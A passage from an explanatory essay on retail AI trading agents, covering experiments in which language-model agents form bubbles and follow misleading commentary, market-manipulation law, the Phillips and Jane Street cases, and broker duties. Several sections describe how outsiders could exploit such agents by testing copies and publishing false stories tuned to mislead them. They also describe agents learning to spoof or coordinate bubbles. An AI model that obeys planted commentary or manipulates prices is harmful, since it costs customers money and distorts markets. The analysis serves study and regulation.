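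The agents also expected price trends to continue. For each percentage point the price rose in the latest round, their forecast of the rise over the next ten rounds was 0.4 to 0.6 points higher. Ten rounds was half the length of this market, and the average price rose early and then fell back towards 14. Expecting a trend to last a little longer can be correct when other traders are chasing it. The agents acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do. People often put off trading or forget to trade, which limits the damage from a bad forecast.

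Bubble sizes varied greatly between models. The table shows the price's typical distance from 14 (the square root of the average squared error) in markets where every agent used the same model.

| Family | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 10.7 (3.1 70B) | 0.2 (3.3 70B) |
| Gemini | 7.0 (2.0 Flash) | 0.5 (2.5 Flash Lite) |
| Claude | 4.3 (3.5 Sonnet) | 5.2 (3.7 Sonnet) |

All of these models are much older than the ones Robinhood now offers, and the later version did far better in two of the three families. But an accurate price doesn't prove that the agents traded well. In the Llama 3.3 markets, all the agents' portfolios had almost the same value. The random payments would have made portfolios with different numbers of shares differ in value, so these agents must have traded very little. When Llama 3.3 shared a market with other models, the typical error rose to 2.9.

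The agents also had to write down their plans, which during bubbles more often described buying an overpriced share to sell it to someone else later. An agent that does this is gambling on timing and may know the share's real value, but some agents will still be holding the shares when the price falls.

### What instructions can change

Ouyang and Sui then added an instruction to every agent's prompt, encouraging or discouraging one tendency at a time. The average price was 16.96 without any such instruction. It rose to 22.28 when the agents had instructions to chase trends, and fell to 15.44 when they had instructions to rely on value instead. (The paper's text describes these figures as scores for each tendency, but they make sense only as prices.)

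Discouraging the disposition effect or loss aversion made no significant difference, but encouraging loss aversion lowered the average price to 14.09, closer to the true value than under any other instruction. One bias can offset another because a trader who fears losses is less willing to join a bubble, so removing a single bias from an agent won't always improve the market it trades in.

The instructions to focus on value had an unusual advantage because the prompt included the value. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), the agents had to work it out themselves. They traded shares in five large American companies at actual 2024 prices, and every ten trading days they chose whether to follow price patterns or company accounts. The prompts gave each of four traits to half of the 32 agents.

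In all four models tested, agents told to be loss averse were more likely to keep their approach after their returns had worsened, as theory predicts. Agents told to respond to gaps between price and value didn't reliably do so in any model. Agents told to follow the majority behaved as theory predicts in one model, and agents told to switch to whichever approach had earned more did so in another. Both of these results were only just statistically significant, and Li and colleagues ran 16 tests, so chance alone would produce about one such result.

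This experiment measured how well models play an assigned role, so it provides little evidence about the biases they have without one. But customers also assign roles, sometimes without meaning to. A customer who tells an agent to "never sell at a loss" has probably turned the disposition effect into a rule that the agent will follow. The instruction to "buy only what is undervalued" may have much less effect, since the agent still has to work out what a share is worth.

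### When agents make the same mistake

A flaw in a model can affect everyone who uses it, whereas a bad instruction mainly affects the customer who wrote it. Ross, So and colleagues simulated a share whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90 in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026). Some traders were language-model agents that received a rough estimate of this value, and the rest bought and sold at random. The price followed the true value more closely as the researchers replaced more of the random traders with agents.

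In markets with no random traders left, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general tests, but it reacted most cautiously when the price was wrong. These errors are small compared with the bubbles in Ouyang and Sui's markets, where the average price was about 21 percent too high. Ross and colleagues used newer models, and they used a formula to move the price instead of having agents trade with each other, so it isn't clear which difference matters more.

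The result reversed when all the agents read the same eight misleading comments in each round, with the claim that the estimate of value was 25 to 30 percent too high. In markets made up entirely of language-model agents, the error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42 percent of Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100 percent when the commentary was neutral. This isn't clearly a cognitive bias, because the comments included instructions to trade on a lower estimate, and a person might also believe eight commentators who all agreed.

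Mistakes do the most damage when agents make them together. Ross and colleagues express this with a formula for the variance of the average error of N agents:

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-\rho}{N}+\rho\right)$$

Here σ² is the variance of one agent's error, and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors. "Error" means any part of a decision that the gap between price and value doesn't explain, so it can include sensible reactions to other things. The researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and found a variance of 0.021 for a single model. They estimated that averaging any number of models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. Averaging 100 agents would give a variance of 0.0101, compared with 0.0002 if their errors were independent.

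The correlation was stronger between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference. A customer who chooses Anthropic over OpenAI may therefore gain less independence than they expect. However, the evidence is weaker than 21 pairs would suggest, because they all came from the same seven models.

Correlated behaviour becomes a risk when the information the agents share is wrong and too few other traders are willing or able to correct the price. Robinhood's agents are unlikely to move a large company's share price at their present numbers, but they could move the price of a thinly traded share. Many of them may also use the same information, because the service includes temporary free access to a set of data providers.

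### Practising on a copy

None of these studies trained an agent to exploit the others, so we can only infer how easy it would be. Human traders share errors too, but now anyone can rent the model that the victims use. Dezfouli and colleagues needed records from hundreds of people to build an imperfect imitation of a human player. Someone who wants to exploit customers of GPT-6 Luna can show the model thousands of invented price charts and news stories, including situations that have never occurred in a real market, and record what it would buy.

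Robinhood's support page suggests asking an agent to build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. If an outsider makes this request a thousand times and the same thinly traded share appears in most of the answers, the outsider can buy the share before customers' agents do. The outsider can then sell once those agents have pushed up the price, as in the earlier example with feedback traders. This is passive exploitation if the customers' agents would have bought the share anyway.

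The outsider could also trigger the purchases by publishing a false story written to influence the model. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov have studied how manipulated news can mislead language-model trading systems. An attacker with a copy of the model could test many versions of a story in private and publish only the most effective one.

An outsider would still face obstacles. They can't see the customers' holdings or exact instructions, the same model can give different answers to the same request, and an update can suddenly change its behaviour. Rivals can also run the same tests and buy first. But standing instructions make the outsider's task easier. Another example on the support page tells the agent to buy $100 of a share whenever its price falls 2 percent or more in a day. If many customers copied it, their trigger would be as easy to guess as the round-number prices where stop-loss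 orders cluster.

### When delegation helps

Delegating trades to an agent should make people harder to exploit if their mistakes come from failing to carry out a sensible plan. Suppose a customer wants 80 percent of their money in a broad share fund and 20 percent in bonds, and has the agent restore this split twice a year. The agent only has to do arithmetic, so its trades don't depend on what the customer paid, and a false news story has little effect on them. The algorithms that Liaudinskas studied in Copenhagen, which probably followed fixed rules, sold winners and losers at nearly the same rate. An ordinary program could manage this customer's portfolio just as well as a language model.

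If the customer instead asks the agent to find shares that are about to rise, the model's judgement replaces their own. It may be better on average, but any weakness in it affects everyone who uses the model, and outsiders can study that weakness in advance. A customer who tells the agent to buy whatever is going up keeps their old weakness, and the agent will act on it without the fatigue or second thoughts that might stop a person.

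Having customers approve each trade doesn't guarantee protection either. A customer may catch an absurd order, but they may also accept every sale of a winner and reject every sale of a loser, which brings back the disposition effect. Robinhood could measure how often this happens, because it has records of both the agent account and the accounts in which the same customer trades unaided. The comparison would need care, since customers may treat the agent as an experiment and give it only money they can afford to lose.

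## When does exploiting biased traders count as market manipulation?

The main American and European provisions on market manipulation deal with artificial prices, false signals and the purpose behind a trade, in different combinations. None of them mentions cognitive biases, so an agent can routinely profit from traders' biases without breaking these rules. It can also break them by manipulating a market in which nobody is biased.

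### What the laws require

For shares traded in the United States, the provision closest to induced exploitation is section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act (U.S. Code, Title 15). It prohibits a series of transactions that moves a security's price, or creates active trading in it, "for the purpose of inducing" other people to buy or sell. The trading can be "actual or apparent", which suggests that genuine purchases count. Section 9(a)(1), which covers sham trades that leave ownership unchanged, requires the purpose of creating a false or misleading appearance, but section 9(a)(2) does not include those words.

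The Code of Federal Regulations' *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* (1948), better known as Rule 10b-5, prohibits fraud in connection with buying or selling a security. It covers schemes to defraud, false statements and half-truths. The rule applies only to deceptive conduct, whether or not the price moves.

Futures and swaps come under the Commodity Exchange Act, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces through two rules it adopted in 2011. Rule 180.1 follows Rule 10b-5 and covers manipulation by fraud, for which recklessness is enough. The CFTC defines recklessness as conduct so far below ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person didn't know what they were doing. Rule 180.2 covers price manipulation without fraud. The CFTC must prove that the accused could influence the price, specifically intended to create an artificial one, and succeeded.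 An artificial price is one that doesn't reflect legitimate supply and demand. An attempt requires only the same intent and some step towards carrying it out.

The same Act bans spoofing, which it defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution (quoted in *Deterring Disruption in the Derivatives Markets*). Under that definition, an order can be spoofing even if the price doesn't move and nobody is deceived. According to King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*, the CFTC must show a degree of intent beyond recklessness.

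Europe puts more weight on effects. Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), treats a trade or order as manipulation if it is likely to give a misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or to hold a price at an artificial level. This part of the article doesn't mention intent. Traders have a defence if they can show that they both acted for legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the authorities accept. After leaving the European Union, the United Kingdom kept this test almost word for word, mainly changing the references to trading venues and public authorities.

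| Provision | Effect on price | False signal or deception | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| US section 9(a)(2) | A price move or active trading | Not in the text | Purpose of inducing others to trade |
| US Rule 10b-5 | Not needed | Needed | Intent, or generally recklessness |
| US Rule 180.1 (futures and swaps) | Not needed | Needed | Intent or recklessness |
| US Rule 180.2 (futures and swaps) | An artificial price that the accused caused | Not needed | Specific intent to create it |
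| US spoofing ban (futures and swaps) | Not needed | No separate proof needed | Intent to cancel the order |
| EU and UK Article 12(1)(a) | A likely artificial price is enough | A likely misleading signal is enough | Not in the text |

### Betting against an error

An agent that buys from owners hurrying to lock in their gains after good news, and then holds the shares, should be safe under every provision in the table. It isn't trying to make anyone sell, its bids are genuine, and its purchases push the price towards the share's value.

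Buying from people who are making a mistake isn't manipulation just because the agent's owner knows why they are making it. Rule 10b-5 prohibits leaving out a fact if the omission makes a statement misleading, but an anonymous buyer on an exchange makes no statement to the sellers. (A broker trading with its own customers has further duties.) Trading in large amounts doesn't turn a bet into manipulation either. In *United States v. Phillips* (2025), the Second Circuit repeated an earlier ruling that short selling is not manipulative by itself, even in high volumes.

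The same reasoning probably protects an outsider who tests a popular language model, works out which shares its users' agents will buy, and buys first. It doesn't protect them if they publish a false story to trigger the purchases. Article 12 covers anyone who spreads information that they knew, or should have known, was false, and Rule 10b-5 covers untrue statements. Arguing that only software read the story would probably not help, since the software was spending people's money.

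### Trading to cause an error

In the earlier example, an agent's purchases pushed a share's price from 100 to 101, and feedback traders responded by buying. If an investigator can prove that the agent's owner wanted this response, section 9(a)(2) fits the case almost perfectly, because the agent made a series of transactions that raised the price, and their purpose was to make others buy.

The other provisions are harder to apply. Under Rule 10b-5, the owner can argue that a real purchase is not deceptive. If the asset were a future, the CFTC would have to prove that 101 was an artificial price before it could use Rule 180.2. In Europe, a regulator could argue that the purchases gave a misleading signal about demand because the agent planned to reverse them within minutes. Article 12 lists orders that "initiate or exacerbate a trend" as an example of conduct to watch for, but only where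 they create a false or misleading signal.

Manipulation is harder to identify when a trade has mixed purposes. Suppose an agent has genuine good news about a company. It would buy 60 shares on the news alone, but it buys 100 because a bigger price jump will attract trend chasers. In the Phillips case, the trial judge told the jury that a trade with two purposes is not manipulative if the trader would have made it at the same time and in the same manner for the legitimate purpose alone. By that standard, buying 60 shares is lawful, but buying 100 may not be, because the agent bought the extra 40 only to attract trend chasers. To apply this test, an investigator would have to know that the agent would have bought only 60 shares on the news alone.

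In De Long and colleagues' model, the speculators who buy ahead of feedback traders are each too small to move the price alone. None could create the trend or have much reason to intend it, so probably none would be liable for manipulation, even though together they cause the feedback traders' losses. A single large agent that had the same effect would be much more likely to be liable.

### Can a genuine trade be manipulative?

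American courts have not settled whether trading with real orders, and without lying to anyone, can be manipulation because of the trader's purpose. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg, in *Naked Open-Market Manipulation and Its Effects*, describe a sharp split among the federal appeals courts. "Naked" means that the trader has no other position, such as an option, that gains from the price move. Economists disagree about whether this kind of manipulation is possible.

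Naked manipulation can be profitable when biased traders buy merely because the price has risen, and the evidence on trend chasing shows that some do. The sceptics' case, which appears in a federal appeals court opinion published by FindLaw, depends on nobody doing so. Sceptics argue that someone who buys shares only to raise the price and then sell will probably fail, because it is hard to push a price up alone and the later sales may push it back down by as much. The law would then hardly need to punish such schemes. Their argument is correct for the worked example without feedback traders, in which the agent earned nothing.

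A trader with a side bet on a price can profit from moving it without exploiting biased traders. Neil Phillips, a British hedge fund manager, had bought an option for about $2 million that would pay $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 rand, even for a moment. Around midnight in London on Christmas Day 2017, with American and European markets closed, Phillips told a banker to sell dollars until the rate went through 12.50. The banker sold $725 million in less than an hour. Phillips stopped the selling as soon as the rate touched 12.499.

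Every one of those trades was genuine, but a jury convicted Phillips of commodities fraud, and the Second Circuit upheld the conviction in September 2025. In some cases, the judges wrote, intent is "the only factor" that separates legitimate trading from manipulation. They also held that the jury didn't have to find an artificial exchange rate. The jury did have to find that Phillips made the trades in order to move the rate and defraud whoever owed the $20 million, not just that Phillips knew the trades would move it. In April 2026, Phillips's lawyers at Hecker Fink (2026) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Their questions concern which trades and which countries the statute covers, so a ruling might not change how courts treat intent.

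An agent that pushes a currency through a round number to set off stop-loss orders does something very similar to what Phillips did. The main difference is that Phillips defrauded the other side of an existing contract, whereas the agent has no contract with the people whose orders it triggers. The judgment makes it easier to imagine a prosecution for triggering stop-loss orders this way, but it doesn't settle whether one would succeed.

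Intent was not enough in a 2018 case against the trading firm DRW. The CFTC accused DRW of manipulating the price of an interest-rate contract, but the judge ruled for the firm because the CFTC had not proved that the price was artificial (Shearman & Sterling, *Following Bench Trial, Southern District Of New York Finds That CFTC Failed*). The judge remarked that it is not illegal to be smarter than one's counterparties. The ruling is consistent with the outcome in Phillips's case because Phillips faced a fraud charge, while DRW was accused under the older ban on price manipulation. Together, the outcomes give the authorities a reason to prefer fraud charges when the trades were real.

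Fletcher (2018), in *Legitimate Yet Manipulative*, argues that only trades that make markets less efficient and undermine their integrity should count as manipulation. In a later summary of the article, Fletcher calls American regulators' focus on intent inherently flawed. A test based on harm fits the distinction between passive and induced exploitation fairly well. Passively buying from owners who sell too cheaply moves the price towards the share's value, while starting a trend in order to sell into it moves the price away. The test doesn't depend on a trader's intent, but it requires knowing what the share was worth, which is often just as hard to establish. It is also difficult to apply to speculators who react to real news but push the price too far.

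Practising lawyers have attacked the use of recklessness in particular. In a law journal, Stuart and colleagues describe the CFTC's position that it can pursue large traders who "recklessly" affect prices through genuine trading. But a pension fund that places a big order also knows it will affect the price. Arnold & Porter's *Tracking the Expansion of CFTC's Manipulation Rule* (2022) questions why the CFTC shouldn't have to prove an artificial price if it relies on the impact of large orders. It adds that in most, if not all, of these cases, the CFTC seems to have believed that the trader intended to manipulate, but didn't want to have to prove it.

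Even convictions do not always stand. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) describes how the Second Circuit overturned the conviction of Mark Johnson, a former head of currency trading at a large bank, after he had served a two-year sentence.

### The case against Jane Street

A dispute in India concerns real trades and involves far more retail traders. SEBI, the market regulator, accuses the American trading firm Jane Street of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. It made the allegations in an interim order on July 3, 2025, without giving the firm a hearing. Jane Street denies them. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) includes the order.

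The order's main example is January 17, 2024, when options on the index were about to expire. The index opened 3.2 percent lower after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. According to SEBI, Jane Street then did the following:

- From 9:15 to 11:47, it bought ₹43.7 billion of the banks' shares and futures. In most of the shares, it accounted for 15 to 25 percent of all trading while it was buying.
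- During the same period, it sold call options on the index, which gain when the index rises, and bought put options, which gain when it falls. Together, these were equivalent to a bet of ₹321 billion on a fall.
- From 11:49 until the market closed, it sold practically all the shares and futures, at a loss. The index fell and the options gained much more than the shares lost.

The difference in size between Jane Street's options position and its position in shares and futures is central to SEBI's case. With the positions it held that morning, a 1 percent fall in the index would have lost Jane Street about ₹0.44 billion on the shares and futures and earned it about ₹3.2 billion on the options. SEBI puts the firm's profit for the day at ₹7.35 billion. It alleges that the morning purchases held the index up, which let Jane Street sell calls at higher prices and buy puts at lower ones, and that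 the afternoon sales pushed the index down.

SEBI reports the same pattern on 14 other days. On six more days, it alleges a strategy called extended marking the close, in which a trader moves the index late on expiry day to raise the final value of its options. Other option holders would lose from this whatever they believed, because the closing index determines their payout. SEBI puts the total unlawful gains at ₹48.4 billion (₹4,843 crore, or more than $500 million), according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026).

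Jane Street has described its trading as index arbitrage. If options imply an index of 47,000 while the shares imply 46,600, a trader can buy the shares, sell the index through options and earn the 400-point difference when the two prices meet. SEBI's order itself describes such trading as a desirable link between the markets. Index arbitrage would explain buying bank shares while betting against the index.

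The amounts are harder to explain as arbitrage. An arbitrageur normally holds roughly equal amounts on each side, but Jane Street's options position was more than seven times as large as its position in shares and futures. Someone replicating the index would buy each share in proportion to its weight, but HDFC Bank, one of the largest members of the index, made up only about 7 percent of the purchases. Jane Street could have combined some arbitrage with a separate bet that bank shares would fall. That would be lawful if it had reasons to buy the shares other than moving the index. Whether it had such reasons is close to the question the Phillips jury had to answer, though Indian law has its own tests.

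Some of SEBI's evidence is weaker than it looks. To measure Jane Street's influence, SEBI added up how far the price of each of its trades was above or below that of the previous trade. Weighted across the index, these differences came to +49,048 points for Jane Street and −49,194 for everyone else. The index stood at about 46,600, so if the first figure measured Jane Street's effect, the index would have fallen below zero without it. The sums show that Jane Street bought aggressively, but not how much this raised the index. It is more persuasive that the index rose about 600 points in the first eight minutes, while Jane Street bought ₹5.7 billion of the six main shares and their futures, although some of that rise could have been an ordinary rebound from the steep fall at the opening.

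SEBI also chose the days for closer study mainly from Jane Street's 30 most profitable days in these options. It stresses that profit is not evidence of wrongdoing, but this selection is less likely to include days when the firm traded the same way and lost money. Those days could show whether the strategy reliably moved the index.

SEBI's claim that Jane Street misled retail traders rests on how few option traders deal in the shares. On January 17, about 1.6 million people and firms traded Bank Nifty options, while only 4,675 traded all three of the index's largest shares. SEBI argues that most option traders therefore take their signals from an index that others determine, and that Jane Street misled and enticed them by moving it. Some may have bought calls because the index was rising, as feedback traders do. Others may have used a standard formula that takes the index level as an input,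 and so gives the wrong answer when that level is distorted. SEBI doesn't need to separate the two groups, because its case depends on influence over prices. The case would be the same if no trader had a cognitive bias and a person had entered every order.

Kochuveedan's *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (2026) reports that Jane Street told the Securities Appellate Tribunal in September 2026 that earlier reviews by SEBI and the exchange had found no evidence of manipulation. Jane Street denied manipulation again in October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). The immediate dispute is over Jane Street's request for order logs that include times, prices and counterparties. SEBI says it has supplied everything it relied on, and that counterparties are irrelevant because it doesn't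 allege collusion with them. But they seem quite relevant to the claim about retail traders, since the logs would show who sold puts to Jane Street and bought its calls.

On October 7, the tribunal asked SEBI to specify which documents it had shared with Jane Street beyond what the law required, according to Business Standard's *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty* (2026). The tribunal reserved its decision on the records on October 21, and SEBI told it that the matter was still under investigation. Jane Street is allowed to trade in India again because it deposited the disputed gains in escrow.

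SEBI has since accused two related Indian companies of a similar pattern, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). The companies allegedly used futures trades to distort prices and profit from options on smaller, less heavily traded shares.

### When nobody planned the strategy

Courts often infer intent from what people wrote and said. Phillips told the banker that the aim was to "trade thru" 12.50. In the Seventh Circuit's spoofing case *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the evidence included testimony from the programmer, who had designed the software to avoid filling its large orders. Byrd's simulated agent learned to spoof because it was rewarded for profit, so a court would find no such instructions.

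A firm can still be responsible for a strategy that its agent learned. If its engineers reward the agent for attracting trend chasers, they have the purpose that section 9(a)(2) requires, even if the agent works out the details. If tests show the agent placing large orders and cancelling them whenever they are about to trade, and the firm deploys it anyway, the firm may be reckless. A prior warning would strengthen the case against the firm. In February 2025, for example, the exchange told Jane Street to avoid certain trading patterns, and SEBI alleges that the firm was still running very large positions in May. But a firm that tested its agent carefully and missed the problem was negligent at most, and the CFTC states that Rule 180.1 doesn't cover negligence.

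Recklessness may not help much when the orders are real. In the Phillips case, the intent to deceive turned an ordinary currency trade into a fraud. If an agent learns to start trends with genuine purchases and nobody at the firm wants or expects this, no one has that intent, and it is hard to identify anything else deceptive that the firm could have been reckless about. This looks like the largest gap in American law for induced exploitation.

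Knowledge can also be spread across a firm's employees. One engineer may know that the agent trained in a simulator full of trend chasers, while a compliance officer sees that crowds of buyers keep following its orders. Neither alone knows enough to recognise the strategy. American courts disagree about whether to add together what different employees know. The CFTC declined to rule out doing so, partly because this approach gives companies a reason to communicate better internally.

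Software has one advantage as a source of evidence, because investigators can retrain and rerun it. They could train one copy of the agent in a market with feedback traders and another in the same market without them. If only the first copy learns to buy heavily before news is public and sell into the rise, its trades depend on the reaction they provoke from feedback traders. This comparison is a practical version of the question in the Phillips instructions of whether the trader would have traded the same way for a legitimate reason. Removing the feedback traders only after training would not answer that question, because the agent would keep buying as it had learned to do when they were present. The result would show what purpose the strategy serves, but not necessarily that any person had that purpose.

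### Are new rules necessary?

In April 2025, the Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that models might learn that periods of market stress increase their profits, and act to make such periods more likely. This could happen without anyone at the firm intending it. An agent that learned to trigger stop-loss orders would be a small-scale example, and an American prosecutor would still have to find someone with the necessary intent.

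In simulations Itay Goldstein ran with Dou and Ji, agents coordinated price bubbles without communicating or sharing an intention. A regulator looking for an agreement between firms or a message revealing a plan would find neither, which is why Goldstein calls for a new approach to regulation.

In *AI Trading and the Limits of EU Law Enforcement in Deterring Market Manipulation* (2022), the legal scholar Alessio Azzutti also criticises the EU's existing system, arguing that it can't credibly deter manipulation by learning agents. Azzutti proposes a definition of manipulation based on harm, and liability that covers the different people and firms behind an agent. Filippo Annunziata, another legal scholar, considers the EU's existing rules sufficient but argues that supervisors need better tools to apply them.

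Annunziata has the stronger case on the wording of Article 12. A spoofing strategy that an agent has learned gives a misleading signal about demand whether or not anyone planned it, so the firm can't avoid liability by showing that it had no bad intent. An opaque agent makes the defence harder, because the firm must show legitimate reasons for trades it may be unable to explain. The European Union also bans attempted manipulation, but it is hard to see how there could be an attempt without intent.

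Even in Europe, it is less clear whether genuine purchases count as manipulation. An agent that buys 100 shares truthfully signals that someone wants 100 shares. Calling that signal misleading because the agent will soon sell them would apply equally to every short-term trader. If a regulator then cites the agent's plan to profit from trend chasers, the test depends on intent again. The regulator could instead argue that the price was artificial, but would then have to show what the price should have been. Azzutti's focus on harm doesn't remove that difficulty, though the proposals on liability would make it clearer who is responsible for the agent.

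Azzutti also has good reason to doubt deterrence, because a broad ban deters little if supervisors can't detect violations. To retrain an agent, for instance, they would need its reward, its training data and a record of every version that traded. In 2011, an association of petroleum marketers asked the CFTC to require logs for trading algorithms and notices of significant changes to their code, including changes in how they interpret news. The CFTC declined because the request was outside the scope of its new rules, but it added that poor supervision could count against a firm in a manipulation case.

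## What do firms owe biased traders who are their own customers?

A firm trading with strangers on an exchange owes them little beyond honesty, because neither side knows who the other is or has asked the other for help. A broker owes its customers more because it handles their orders and controls what they see while they decide. An investment adviser, whom clients pay for judgement, usually owes them loyalty as well as care. These duties are the main protection against interface exploitation, since manipulation law mostly covers prices and false signals in the market.

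The broker's assistant described earlier can prompt a loss-averse customer to sell by showing today's price instead of the loss since purchase. Both displays are accurate, the broker has to show something, and selling may even be sensible. The broker exploits the customer when it chooses a display because it will produce a fee. Many rules for brokers were not written to cover a choice between two accurate displays.

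### Recommendations in the United States

Since June 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required American brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest, and not put their own interest first, when they recommend a security or an investment strategy. They must disclose their conflicts of interest, have policies for dealing with them, and take reasonable care over the recommendation. Investment advisers owe a broader fiduciary duty, which covers the whole relationship with the client.

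The regulation applies only when a broker "recommends" something. Whether a message is a recommendation depends on the circumstances, especially whether it urges the customer to act and how closely the broker has tailored it to that person. "You should sell this share" is a recommendation, while a screen showing today's price almost certainly isn't. A notification that a share has risen 8 percent, sent only to people who usually buy after a rise, falls in between. The assistant in the example could therefore pick the display that earns a fee without clearly breaking the regulation. The broker must still seek a good price for the sale and avoid misleading statements, but neither duty covers whether the customer should have been nudged into selling.

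State regulators have sometimes gone further. In 2020, Massachusetts accused Robinhood of using game-like features to encourage inexperienced customers to trade often. Robinhood paid $7.5 million in January 2024 to settle that case and another about a data breach. Because the case settled, it didn't establish how far the state's rules reach.

### The proposal the SEC withdrew

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to close this gap in July 2023. Its proposal covered technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour, including design features that make no recommendations. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the aim was to stop firms from using such technology to influence investors in ways that benefit the firm and harm the investors. If a firm's technology put the firm's interest first, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict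 or neutralize its effect, as Stinson's *SEC Withdraws Proposed Rules Affecting Investment Advisers, Funds and Broker-Dealers* also describes, and disclosing the conflict would not have satisfied this requirement.

Suppose a broker trains a model to choose each customer's notifications and rewards it for every trade that follows. The broker could remove the conflict of interest by no longer rewarding the model for trades. In Dezfouli's trust game, the choice of reward determined whether the adversary took people's money or shared it. But if the broker instead rewarded the model for the time customers spent in the app, the result might be much the same, because people who look at prices more often have more chances to trade.

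The best argument for the proposal is that disclosure does little to help a biased customer. A customer can read that the broker earns money from trades and still react to the way the screen presents a loss. The customer also sees only one version of the screen, while the broker can compare thousands.

Opponents thought the proposal covered far too much. The Insured Retirement Institute, an industry body quoted in 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*, objected to "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens" on technology and data. The SEC itself said that even a basic financial model in a spreadsheet could count as covered technology. Most useful features also serve the firm in some way. For example, a reminder to diversify may help customers and also keep them from leaving. Other critics argued that Regulation Best Interest and advisers' duties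 already dealt with conflicts of interest.

The objection that the proposal was too broad is strong, but existing duties are a poor answer to firms exploiting customers through their interfaces, because Regulation Best Interest covers only recommendations. A rule limited to systems that learn from customers' behaviour, and whose reward rises with the firm's trading revenue, would have excluded most spreadsheets. The SEC didn't try such a rule and withdrew the proposal, along with 13 others, in June 2025. Its withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), states that any future action would require a new proposal.

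### When the agent comes from another company

AI agents that trade for retail customers have added a third party to the relationship between firms and their customers. On June 23, 2026, eight House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about such agents (signatories listed in Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026). Their letter (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) cites disclaimers in which brokers state that they do not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit the agents their customers connect.

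The central question is whether a broker's obligations change when the customer uses someone else's agent. The members also asked when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, whether it must act in the user's best interest, and what rules govern its sale of information about a user's portfolio and preferences. The last question matters here because that information can reveal a user's biases. The letter encouraged the SEC to return to the issues in its 2023 proposal.

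The members wanted answers by July 31. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog, found no public reply as of August 13. The SEC could have answered privately or after that date, so this is weak evidence that it stayed silent. The post also notes that the letter was a request from members of the minority party, who had no power to compel an answer.

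Atkins had already addressed part of the problem in a May speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. He said, "Firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy", and added that they must tell investors how they use those tools. He also rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regulatory regime and promised that the SEC would not dictate which models firms use.

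This principle works well for a broker that builds its own assistant, but less well when the broker provides the account, another company provides the model and the customer connects the two, because it isn't obvious who has deployed the tool. The ready-made agents that Robinhood introduced in September are closer to the first case, since the broker chose the models and offers them in its own app. If such an agent proposes a purchase and asks the customer to approve it, there is a good argument that the broker has made a recommendation. The broker can more plausibly say that it only carried out an order when the customer brought the agent from elsewhere.

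Holding a firm responsible for a tool also doesn't settle what the firm is responsible for. A broker could accept responsibility for every screen its software produces and still argue that none of them was a recommendation.

### The British duty not to exploit biases

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) Consumer Duty has since July 2023 required firms to act in good faith towards retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. In its guidance in *PRIN 2A.2 Cross-cutting obligations*, the FCA lists exploiting customers' behavioural biases to mislead them or create demand as an example of bad faith, and tells firms to ensure that no part of their business involves "unfairly exploiting behavioural biases".

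The FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022) mentions the framing effect, which it describes as a tendency to be influenced by the way things are presented. Its examples of bad faith include product features designed to exploit biases and uses of AI that could lead to consumer harm.

If the broker in the example tested both displays and kept whichever earned more fees, it would find it very hard to defend itself under this guidance. A broker that showed everyone their purchase price because customers expect to see it would be much easier to defend, although that display encourages people to hold losing investments. But the Duty requires firms to take account of biases in their dealings with customers, so this broker couldn't ignore the problem if it knew its standard screen led to poor decisions.

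The FCA is explicit about the Duty's limits. Firms may pursue profit, and the Duty doesn't make a broker a fiduciary. Firms don't have to protect customers from investment risks that they reasonably believe the customers understood and accepted, or stop someone who insists on a bad decision after a warning. The word "unfairly" is also open to interpretation. The Duty doesn't help a retail investor who trades with an anonymous hedge fund, because the fund has no part in providing that investor's product or service.

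AI suppliers may also fall outside the Duty. It covers authorised firms that can determine or materially influence retail customers' outcomes, and the guidance excludes firms that only provide IT systems. That exclusion probably doesn't apply to a company whose model generates the text a customer reads, but many such companies aren't authorised firms. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report to the FCA on AI in retail finance, found that about 26 percent of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and that few realise they would have no formal route to compensation.

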